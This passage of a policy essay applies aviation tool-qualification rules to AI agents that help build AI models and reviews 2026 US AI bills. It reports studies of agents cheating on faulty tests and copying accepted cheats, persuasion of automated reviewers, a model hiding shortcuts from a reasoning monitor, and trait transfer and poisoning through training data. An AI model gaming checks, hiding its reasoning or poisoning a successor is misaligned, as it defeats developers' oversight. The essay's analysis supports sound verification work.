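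Sion and April's own testing software was also set up incorrectly. It ran a common type of test without the required inputs, so the test failed on every program, including correct ones. This fault accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that they had first counted as invalid. In 14 of 15 runs, a release rule based on the fresh copy's raw results would have blocked a correct program. They noticed the problem after the model that wrote one of the programs rejected the failures reported by the verifier and explained their cause. The fault caused only delay. A setup error that made every test pass would have been more dangerous, and there would have been no reported failures for a model to dispute.

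Sion and April recommend several rules that fit FAQ D.7. The builder should receive examples of failures but never the verifier's tests, so that it can't write code just to pass those tests. The verifier shouldn't repair the program, because it would then become a second builder. Citing DO-178C, they also propose requiring stronger evidence as the risk increases.

#### Cheating that spreads

The calculation with p, m and c treats errors as accidents. But an agent that wants to pass a check may look for a weakness in it, and other agents may then copy the method. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to measure this. The agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that fails the test, or report the test.

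OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. The cheating rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted and 4% among those that saw only honest work. Most models followed this pattern, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid also added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. In another experiment, a note saying that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

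FAQ D.7 is about preventing the generator from interfering with the checker. In these results, the influence ran the other way, and the checker's past decisions changed what the generators produced. A checker's miss rate on ordinary errors will therefore underestimate its actual miss rate once an agent has found a cheat that passes. The checker may have missed only one ordinary error in 20, but it will miss nearly every copy of that cheat.

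Cheating also spread without any mark of acceptance. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, 30% of the agents were cheating three rounds later when the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when the honest agents posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

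The experiments have limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. The experiments also tested only agents that write code, so they don't show whether an AI reviewer would become more lenient after reading a record of accepted cheats.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in 70% of cases if they continued in the same conversation. If a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents that had started with an empty record. Starting each task with a fresh agent and keeping rejected work out of the shared record would remove much of the effect. Sion and April's best verifier also started with a fresh context, so separate contexts are a better-supported precaution than separate providers.

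Deliberate persuasion is harder to guard against. Zinovyeva and colleagues cite a study by Mitropoulos and others (2026) in which the description attached to a change affected automated reviewers' decisions. An attacker who could practise on a copy of the review system got the change approved in every case tested. A proof checker does not have this weakness because it checks only the proof, not the description.

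### Objectives without an automatic checker

Some objectives in AI development have no formal rule or test that shows whether they have been met. For example, before an agent spends a week on a safety experiment, someone should judge whether the experiment would reveal anything useful. An AI company that automates its safety research would want to automate this judgement too.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed clearly, then asked models which proposal in each pair was better.

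The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Another researcher would agree with them on an estimated 77%. Baig and colleagues found that other models scored as low as about 41%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a result below chance may be bad luck. The researchers also had the advantage of being able to talk to each other before answering. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs that addressed different research questions. Even so, the scores of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do not suggest that this ability improves automatically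 as models get better at other work.

The human scores are a problem for qualifying a checker, because a qualified tool needs a testable requirement and experts don't agree on the right answer for many proposals. Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues raised the figure to 77%, partly by dropping pairs on which people were unsure or the scores were close.

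Models can also appear reliable because they approve nearly everything. *SoundnessBench* (2026) uses 1,099 machine-learning proposals to test whether models recognise unsound ones. With a standard prompt, the older open model Llama 3.3 70B approved every proposal that experts considered sound but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. A developer who looked only at how often the model agreed with accepted work would have missed this problem. When prompted to be more aggressive, the model caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but wrongly rejected about a quarter of the sound ones.

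In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model beat human experts at designing experiments with measurable results. The contrast with the weaker results in TASTE suggests that the difficulty is less with research in general than with research whose value can't be measured.

The evidence for qualification would also need a reviewer. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. The models found some weaknesses but also invented problems and made comments too general to use, so Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

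### AI development tasks that suit this route

An AI developer can leave an agent unqualified if somebody other than the agent has checked the task's specification and an ordinary program can compare the result with that specification. The table applies this test to common tasks.

| Task for the AI agent | Possible checker | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a stated property of a program | A proof checker | Yes, once people have reviewed the property |
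| Make a numerical routine faster | A proof that it gives the same results as the old one | Yes, if the old routine is a good reference |
| Remove listed documents from the training data | A short program that compares the data before and after | Yes |
| Remove all documents about making weapons | A language model or human readers | Only in part |
| Write training code from a short request | Provers and analysers for crashes, overflow and access to files | Only in part |
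| Grade answers to problems with known solutions | A program that compares each answer with the solution | Yes, for the final answer |
| Grade open-ended answers | Another language model | No |
| Choose which safety research to pursue | None that is reliable | No |

Of the two document filters, the one with the exact specification is easier to check. Suppose an agent again writes a filter with a reversed comparison. If people have approved a list of documents to remove, a program of a few lines can confirm that the filter removed every document on the list and no others. A person can read that program in a minute, and its developer could qualify it as an ordinary tool. If the instruction is to remove anything that would help someone make a weapon, the checker has to judge each document. A language model could still catch the reversed comparison, because nearly every decision would be wrong.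 The model would be much less reliable on borderline documents, where the agent is also most likely to make mistakes.

Developers can make some tasks suitable for output checking by dividing them. An agent that writes training code from a short request could first write a specification, which people would review and correct before a fresh agent wrote the code. Reviewers would read a few pages instead of thousands of lines, and a prover could check the parts they had written as formal rules. They would need to understand the specification well enough to notice what it leaves out. Approving a specification without comment would be worse than approving code that way, because every later check would miss the same omission.

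## When the product is a trained model and not only code

A team can verify every line of its training code and still produce a harmful model. Suppose the code trains a model on medical questions and answers, and many of the answers are confident but wrong. The code does exactly what its specification requires, and the finished model gives confident, wrong medical advice. Qualifying the tool that wrote the code would not have helped, because tool qualification guards against errors in turning requirements into code, and there were none here.

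Aviation engineers faced the same problem when they began designing neural networks for aircraft. According to a report from a joint EASA project, quoted in Aviation Today (2021), a compiler translates code that already determines what the program will do, whereas in machine learning "the whole training process influences the output", including the data and the hardware. EASA wrote in 2026 that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and learning process that produced it.

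### The traceability gap

DO-178C requires links between each requirement and the code that implements it. The neural networks that engineers design for aircraft can't provide these links, for the same reason that language models can't. Much of a network's code repeats a calculation like this one:

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x values are inputs, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The same code can run a network that recognises runway signs or one that recommends a cruising altitude, depending on those numbers. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* treats matching the numbers to particular functions as practically impossible.

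Test coverage also reveals almost nothing about unwanted behaviour in a neural network. If an ordinary program sounds a warning below 500 feet, its code has two branches, and a team that tests it only at 1,000 feet will see in the coverage report that one branch never ran. A network does the same arithmetic on every input, so a single random test can run all of its code and produce a coverage figure of 100%.

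DO-178C has a category for files that change what a program does without changing its code, such as configuration tables. A model's weights seem to belong in this category, but the team would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file, which is infeasible for a large network, though practical for a small table of settings.

The paper's solution works only at Level D, where failures have minor effects. It treats the trained network as the software's low-level requirements, for which DO-178C sets no objectives at that level. The team writes ordinary high-level requirements for the network and tests it against them. This is reasonable for an advisory display, but it avoids the traceability gap without closing it.

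### Tools that prepare data and train networks

Aviation already has a data standard, DO-200B, which covers databases such as the navigation database in an aircraft's flight management system. However, *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) points out that DO-200B covers how organisations process data between its origin and its use, and that compliance shows nothing about the data itself. A compliant process could therefore deliver a runway coordinate that was already wrong at its origin.

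*Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development* (Dmitriev, Kaakai et al., 2023) examines how DO-330 and DO-200B classify tools and whether those classes suit machine learning. It proposes extending the qualification criteria to cover tools that manage data or train models, and using qualified tools to make up for some of the checks that engineers can't perform on a neural network. This is the closest published work to a tool rule for AI developers, but it covers neural networks used on aircraft, not general-purpose models that other models help build.

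Criterion 1 needs to be extended here for the same reason it needs new wording for AI developers. It clearly covers a program that converts a trained network into C code, but not one that labels training images, because the images are not part of the airborne software. If the labelling program gets half the stop signs wrong, training will build the mistake into the weights.

EASA's guidance gives applicants a choice much like the rule in DO-178C. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that an applicant must identify the hardware and software used for training, and must qualify them if it claims certification credit for the training process. EASA prefers applicants to rely on that process as little as possible. Applicants freeze the trained model, test it on independent data that reflect real operating conditions, and show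 that moving it to the aircraft's computer has not made it worse.

Applicants who take the preferred route treat the trained model as the output of an unqualified tool and verify it. The medical model would fail this verification if the tests included questions with known correct answers. Verifying the model is therefore a good reply to the objection about flawless code, but it depends on the team knowing which behaviour to test. EASA also asks for a measurable limit on how much worse a model might perform on new inputs than on the data used to develop it. Engineers need to know what inputs to expect to estimate that limit, but a general-purpose language model can receive almost any text.

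### ED-324/ARP6983, the draft standard

EUROCAE and SAE have been working since 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It adds a stage between system design and software development, in which engineers set requirements for the model, prepare the data, and train and verify the model. DO-178C then applies as usual to the code that runs the finished model.

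SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee, lists three restrictions on the first edition:

- The model must not keep learning in service.
- Its developers must have used supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the correct answer.
- Its failure must not be able to cause anything worse than Level C harm.

A frontier language model would fall outside the standard for at least two reasons. Its worst credible use puts it at Level A, and developers train it partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a later edition.

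The standard, ED-324, is late. A first ballot at SAE ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, the committee's EUROCAE web page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The page gave June 2027 as the target for reports on use cases and on how far the standard falls short for reinforcement learning.

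According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft focuses on how a team develops a model and gives too little attention to the deployed model. The FAA wants evidence about the model, including its expected error, how much its output changes when an input changes slightly, and whether the data cover every valid input. This resembles the old complaint that DO-330 requires documents where it should require measurements.

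The FAA has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify one neural network, which recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network performs a Level D function and replaces a conventional algorithm that needed much more computing power. Having that algorithm probably made the evidence easier to collect, since engineers could compare its outputs with the network's. Few networks have such a reference, and developers often use machine learning because nobody could write a conventional algorithm for the task.

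### The Runway Sign Classifier

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues tried to meet the Level C objectives with a system that finds and reads airport signs in camera images. An aircraft might use it to warn the crew, or to brake automatically, if a pilot taxied past a holding position without permission. An earlier version, described by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, had a single network and met only the Level D objectives.

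The new version runs two different networks side by side. Different people developed them in different programming languages and trained them on images from different flight simulators. An ordinary program, the safety monitor, compares the networks' results and marks the output as invalid if they disagree. The team argues that each network therefore needs only Level D assurance, although the whole system is at Level C.

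Each network reports the type of sign and draws a box around it. The monitor requires the same type from both, and measures how well the boxes match:

overlap score = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box

Identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. The team set the minimum at 0.32, so two boxes of equal size can pass when slightly less than half of each overlaps the other. It chose this value to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, not to catch a particular share of errors. The statistics behind the choice also contain a mistake. The paper reports a mean score of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.54, but scores between 0 and 1 with that mean can't have a standard deviation above about 0.47.

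#### Tracing images to requirements

Nobody could trace the model's weights to requirements, so the team traced the data instead. It wrote requirements for the images to cover three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and several distances, heights and camera positions. It then tagged each image with the conditions shown, and a program called DataTrace linked the tags to the requirements. Reviewers could see which conditions had too few images and check a sample of the tags.

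This recovers part of what traceability provides in ordinary software. A reviewer can find out whether the network trained on fog, though not which weights deal with fog. The conditions also combine in 1,296 ways, so the data could cover every condition well and still lack some combination, such as fog at dawn in Boston.

DataTrace could hide a gap by linking an image to the wrong requirement, so a team that relied on its links without checking them would need to qualify the tool. The researchers plan to qualify it using the approach in the 2023 paper on tool qualification.

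#### Which objectives the classifier met

The team examined 23 objectives that apply at Level C but not at Level D. It left out the source code objectives, which it considered no harder to meet for a network than for other software.

| How the team dealt with the objective | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Met it directly | 14 | The requirements are verifiable; the network meets them in tests |
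| Met it by testing the network, not the final program | 4 | The program complies with the low-level requirements |
| Justified it by the use of two networks and a monitor | 5 | The low-level requirements trace to the high-level ones; the tests cover the code's structure |

In its detailed analysis, the team attributes only four of the last five objectives to the two-network design. It leaves the other, on how parts of the program exchange data and control, to conventional methods that the project did not carry out. Those four are the objectives that the traceability gap makes impossible to meet, so the team substituted redundancy for traceability.

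That substitution works only if the networks rarely make the same mistake. The team took sensible steps to separate them, but both networks learned from simulated images and had to meet the same list of conditions. If real signs have a kind of glare that is missing from both simulators, both networks could misread a sign in the same way, and the monitor would pass the error. Knight and Leveson's programmers made some of the same mistakes despite working separately. The important figure is how often both networks are wrong together, but Dmitriev and colleagues report how often they disagree.

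The design also depends on it being safe for the system to give no output. If the monitor rejects an output, the pilot can still look out of the window. An AI developer could use the same arrangement for a narrow task such as labeling documents, by having two models label each document and sending it to a person if the labels differ. The arrangement would be much harder to use for open-ended answers, because two good answers to the same question may have few words in common.

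### A penalty on a model's reasoning

Aviation's main response to the objection is to test the finished model, and AI developers do this too. They also read the reasoning that many language models write before answering, which can reveal cheating that isn't visible in the answer. An accident at Google suggests that training can make this reasoning less useful as evidence.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google's penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose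 from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise is a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, then for every 1,000 at the start of training the figures would be:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

A monitor that caught every mentioned shortcut would have shown a 10% improvement while the model was getting worse, and the number of shortcuts it missed would have roughly quadrupled. A developer who relied on a miss rate measured before training would have badly underestimated the miss rate afterwards.

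The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the process that set the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

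In aviation, checking the output of a tool such as a compiler doesn't make its later errors harder to detect. In this run, the penalty made the reasoning less informative without making the solutions more honest. Google could still detect the rise by testing the solutions themselves. Developers therefore need at least one check that never influences training.

A tool rule would have had a good chance of preventing the accident. The program that assigns penalties affects the weights, so it would fall under the adapted Criterion 1, and its requirements should state what it may and may not use. One requirement would be that the penalty depends only on the solution, which an engineer could test by submitting the same solution twice with different reasoning and checking that the penalty stayed the same. This is an inference from DO-330, and it covers only accidents. If a developer penalised the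 reasoning on purpose, the program would meet its requirements and do the same damage.

### Subliminal learning

Training data that one model writes for another poses a more serious difficulty for output checking. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) showed that a model can pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to the trait.

Researchers instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. A program discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and simple punctuation. The researchers trained a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers and asked it in various ways to name its favourite animal. It chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

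They repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. This time they also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Nearly 10% of the student's answers to ordinary open-ended questions were misaligned, and some recommended violence. The original model gave no misaligned answers, and students of normal teachers gave them less than 1% of the time. Asking a language model to find the trait in the data did not work reliably.

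#### Why it happens

The effect was strongest when teacher and student started from the same weights, and it mostly disappeared when they came from different base models. A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change d. On an input x, this changes the teacher's output by about J·d, where the matrix J records how sensitive each output is to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to imitate that output, its weights move in the direction

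s = Jᵀ · J · d

To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply the two changes together:

d · s = |J · d|²

Because a square can't be negative, imitating the teacher on any input, including a list of numbers, moves the student towards the teacher's weights or at right angles to that direction, never away. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the argument fails. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version for a single small step. Real training takes many steps and uses sampled text instead of exact outputs, so the proof makes the result plausible but doesn't predict its size.

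#### Limits and later work

The experiments were artificial, since few developers would train a model on thousands of number lists from one teacher. In one open model, only some of the animal preferences passed to the student. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) traced most of the effect to a small share of tokens, those where teachers with different preferences would have written something different. Ignoring those tokens during training removed most of the transfer. Even rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

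*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov et al., 2026) reports a more persistent form of the effect. It adapts the method to ordinary text as a deliberate attack. The attack worked between different models, and having another model paraphrase every example did not stop it. Accidental transfer of a trait may therefore be fairly easy to disrupt, but a developer can't rely on filters or a change of base model to stop deliberate transfer.

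#### Verified data from an unverified model

These results undermine DO-178C's exemption for tools whose output somebody verifies. In the number experiments, the program that checked the format worked perfectly, and a person who read all 10,000 answers would have found only numbers. If such a check counted as verification, the teacher would need no qualification. Under an AI version of the rule, inspecting training data should therefore not count as verification of the model that generated it. This conclusion, like those below, is an inference from the standards.

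Examining the teacher would have been more useful. Its owl instruction was easy to see, and the misaligned teacher would have failed the same questions that later revealed the student's misalignment. Language models can't currently qualify at the level Criterion 1 requires, but parts of the process would still help. The developer could record which model wrote each dataset and which base model that model came from, as DO-330's configuration management would require for any tool. The developer could also test the teacher for every trait that would be unacceptable in the student, and test the student before and after training on the data.

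None of this would reliably catch a trait that nobody thought to test for or that appears only in rare situations. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's experiment, a few people could have read Claude Sonnet 5's best set of training examples in a week and corrected every factual error, but they would still have needed separate evidence about Sonnet 5.

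## Who would require and enforce qualification

No law requires an AI developer to collect evidence about a model it uses to build another model. An aircraft maker has to collect such evidence about its unverified tools, because otherwise the aviation authority may not approve the aircraft.

### What gives the aviation rule its force

In the United States, a manufacturer needs a type certificate for each new aircraft design, and each aircraft built to that design needs an airworthiness certificate before an airline can fly it. The applicant has to show that the design meets the regulations, and the FAA can withhold the type certificate until it is satisfied with the evidence. The applicant bears the same burden of proof for tools. In its circular on airborne software, the FAA makes the applicant responsible for carrying out the planned work and producing the data supporting every objective.

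The applicant names each tool in its certification plan, so the authority can object to the proposed credit before the project depends on it. The applicant later submits a few summary documents and must hand over any other data about the tool on request. The FAA sometimes chooses not to take part in these exchanges, and the applicant then meets the liaison objectives just by producing the documents. The rule therefore works in large part because the applicant knows an inspector might ask for the data.

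If an authority finds the evidence for a tool unconvincing, it can refuse the certification credit without rejecting the aircraft. The team then goes back to the manual work that the tool would have replaced. Customers won't keep buying a tool that earns them no credit, so aviation authorities can influence toolmakers even though toolmakers have no duty to them.

### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

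The FAA has too few engineers to check everything itself, so US law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to make many findings on its behalf. The system's main weakness is that the manufacturer pays these delegates and manages their careers. Official inquiries into the Boeing 737 MAX examined this in detail.

Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading caused a flight control function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS did what Boeing had specified, but the specification was unsafe. Tool qualification was not at fault, and no official inquiry blamed a compiler, code generator or test program. The case matters here because a rule on tool qualification depends on the same authority and the same kind of delegate.

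The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. During development, Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail surface much further. According to the Department of Transportation's inspector general (2020), the FAA's flight test staff knew about this change, but key certification engineers did not. The panel also found that an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing delegates, and that there were signs of undue pressure on some of the delegates.

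The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) reported that 39% of the delegates who replied to an internal Boeing survey in 2016 perceived potential undue pressure. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, although the safety assessment assumed about four. Some delegates knew this and did not tell the FAA.

Boeing had also rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as only major, which corresponds to Level C. Tool qualification levels follow from such ratings, so a company that underrates the harm will also underqualify its tools.

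Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual delegates at large manufacturers, and managers who interfere with them face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose details of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA had already taken back responsibility for issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, and it returned part of that responsibility to Boeing in September 2025.

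These changes have helped, but they haven't removed the conflict of interest. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against delegates, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and furlough decisions.

### AI models need no equivalent approval

As of early December 2026, no US statute required a company to get approval before it trained, used or released an AI model. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI, but according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), they cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

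The federal government exercises some control without a statute. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also say that one proposed licensing law would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Auditors could examine a developer's tools, but they would have no certification credit to withhold.

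The roles are also divided differently. AdaCore makes a code generator, an aircraft company uses it, and an authority judges the evidence. Anthropic makes Claude, uses Claude to help build later versions, and judges for itself whether the work is good enough. DO-330 allows one company to be both tool developer and tool user, which has the advantage that the user can see everything the developer knows about the tool. But no customer asks Anthropic for the evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes the related complaint that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they choose.

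An authority that approves the finished model could still examine the tools used to build it, as aviation authorities do. If a company needed permission to release Model 3, the authority could ask which parts of the training code Model 2 wrote and who checked them. This would not work for a model that the company never releases, which can still write code for its successors, so an AI rule would need to cover internal use as well.

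### Whether the proposals of late 2026 could carry a tool rule

Three bills or drafts before Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has published a fourth plan. These proposals deal mainly with models as products, so the assessments here of how well each could support a tool rule are inferences.

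| Proposal | When someone could refuse | Who would examine the developer | Main difficulty for a tool rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Before internal or external deployment | Government evaluators inside the company | Most measures start after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Before release | Independent verification organisations | May miss models that stay inside the company |
| FRONTIER Act | When the government judges a model dangerous | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
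| Amodei's outline | Before a much stronger model helps to build the next | Outside testers and embedded evaluators | Not yet a bill |

The SAFE AI Act would need the least change. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the outline its sponsors released in November, and Targeted News Service dates the draft text to 2 December. Evaluators would test a model before the company deployed it internally, so they could examine it before the company used it to build a successor. The draft also provides for civil penalties, so the regulator could penalize a company that broke a tool rule without resorting to a ban.

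According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". A tool rule could use DO-178C's idea of verification to define "meaningful", and an approval without comment would not meet that definition.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is the closest equivalent to a type certificate. The regulator could require evidence about tools in the application. A company could avoid the rule by keeping a model for internal use, unless the evidence for each released model had to cover every earlier model that helped build it.

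*Congress moves at tech pace* describes Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026, as the frontier-oversight core of a broader June draft. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that the June draft would require large developers to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks, follow them, and submit to outside audits. If the July bill keeps this approach, a developer could list its unverified tools in its plan, much as an aircraft company does, and auditors could check whether it kept to the list. But without binding standards, the developer would decide for itself how much evidence each tool needed.

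Independent verification organisations would face some of the pressures that Boeing's delegates faced, especially if developers choose and pay them. Supervising the auditors would matter as much as the audits. The FAA had formal authority over Boeing's delegates but too few people to use it well. LawAI reports that the June draft would put CAISI in charge of the auditing system and authorise $100 million a year for it.

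*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier AI. The speed limit is the most useful for a tool qualification rule. It would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helped build the next one. A model becomes a tool when it starts that work, so an evaluator could use the wait to examine it as a tool.

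Some of the evidence would not take long to gather. Supporting an error rate of one per 100,000 would require checking 300,000 changes. At half an hour each, that would take about 290 people working full-time for 90 days, or 440 for 60 days. A large company could pay for that, but might struggle to find enough people who understand the code.

The prospects for these plans are uncertain. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and that their leaders want a bill, but that the White House may oppose it.

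### Cost, delay and the position of large firms

At Taft's rule of thumb of $50 per line for TQL-1, qualifying a tool with a million lines of code would cost $50 million. A language model currently can't be qualified at TQL-1 at any price, so most of an AI developer's cost would probably come from paying people to verify the agent's work or writing ordinary programs to check it. The developer would also lose some of the speed that made the agent worth using.

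Delay could also do harm. A rule that made developers check every experiment would slow all research, including safety research like that done by Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents. Foreign competitors might not follow the rule, and Amodei rejects a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The best reply is to limit the rule to work that ends up in a model the company deploys, internally or externally. Agents could then try hundreds of training methods without qualification, and people would verify only the few that the company adopted. Aviation makes a similar exemption for Level E software. The limit would not help a company that wants agents to run the whole process from research to deployment, but an undetected error matters most in that use.

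Another objection is that regulation protects the companies that can afford to comply. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfavorable reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Some suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic would help shape rules that its smaller rivals would also have to follow.

Lawmakers can exempt smaller companies. The June draft covered only developers with revenues above $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a company with little revenue could train a dangerous model with money from investors.

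A tool rule could also favour large firms, and a revenue threshold wouldn't prevent this. Many smaller developers rent coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. To qualify an agent at TQL-4 or above, they would need evidence that only the vendor could supply, and the vendor could withhold it from a competitor. They could still verify the agent's output or qualify the agent for a narrow checking task at TQL-5 without the vendor's help. A regulator could also require vendors to provide the evidence on equal terms.

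### The pace of standards and of AI

DO-330 is under revision. *Aviation Software Standards*, the web page of the responsible EUROCAE committee, gives 30 June 2029 as the target date for the revised European edition, ED-215A. The page does not list a new edition of DO-178C, which contains the rule on when a tool needs qualification, so that rule will probably stay the same.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. From 5 December 2026, the target date for ED-215A is 30.8 months away:

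30.8 / 3.6 ≈ 8.6 doublings

2^(30.8/3.6) ≈ 380

The longest time horizon for public models was 27 hours. If the trend continued, the time horizon would exceed 10,000 hours by the target date, or about five years of full-time work. This is an extrapolation rather than a forecast, since trends can slow and METR finds the capabilities increasingly hard to measure. But even if each doubling took twice as long, the time horizon would double more than four times by then, to about 520 hours, or three months of full-time work.

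After a new edition is published, authorities must still recognise it. The FAA issued its first circular on DO-178C in July 2013, 19 months after RTCA published the standard. A similar delay would push recognition of the revised DO-330 into 2031. Legislation can be slow too. The 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act takes effect would allow five doublings, or a 32-fold increase.

Some parts of a tool rule would survive such changes better than others. Asking whether anyone verified a tool's output is as useful for a coding agent in 2026 as it was for a code generator in 2011. The tests needed to show that an agent is reliable will change much faster. Legislators could therefore put the duty to qualify tools into law and let a regulator update the accepted forms of evidence every few months.

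### The least a tool rule would contain

A minimal rule for AI developers, adapted from aviation's, would require them to list each use of AI whose output they don't verify, assign it a qualification level, and provide evidence appropriate to that level. They would need new approval after a change, and an outside reviewer would read the evidence. No published author appears to have proposed this combination.

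The register would list every use of AI whose unverified output affects a deployed model or the decision to deploy it. Under a similar framework, proposed in October by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, companies would disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). EASA similarly advises aviation authorities to start by identifying where safety-related work, including their own, already uses or may soon use AI.

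A few entries might look like this, for a model that belongs at Level A:

| Unverified use | Level | Can a language model qualify? | What the developer would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent writes a filter for training data | TQL-1 | No | Have engineers verify the filter, or check its results with an ordinary program |
| An agent's tests replace code review | TQL-4 | No | Restore the review and keep the tests |
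| A model checks code comments, and no other check stops | TQL-5 | Perhaps | Compare its findings with those of human reviewers |

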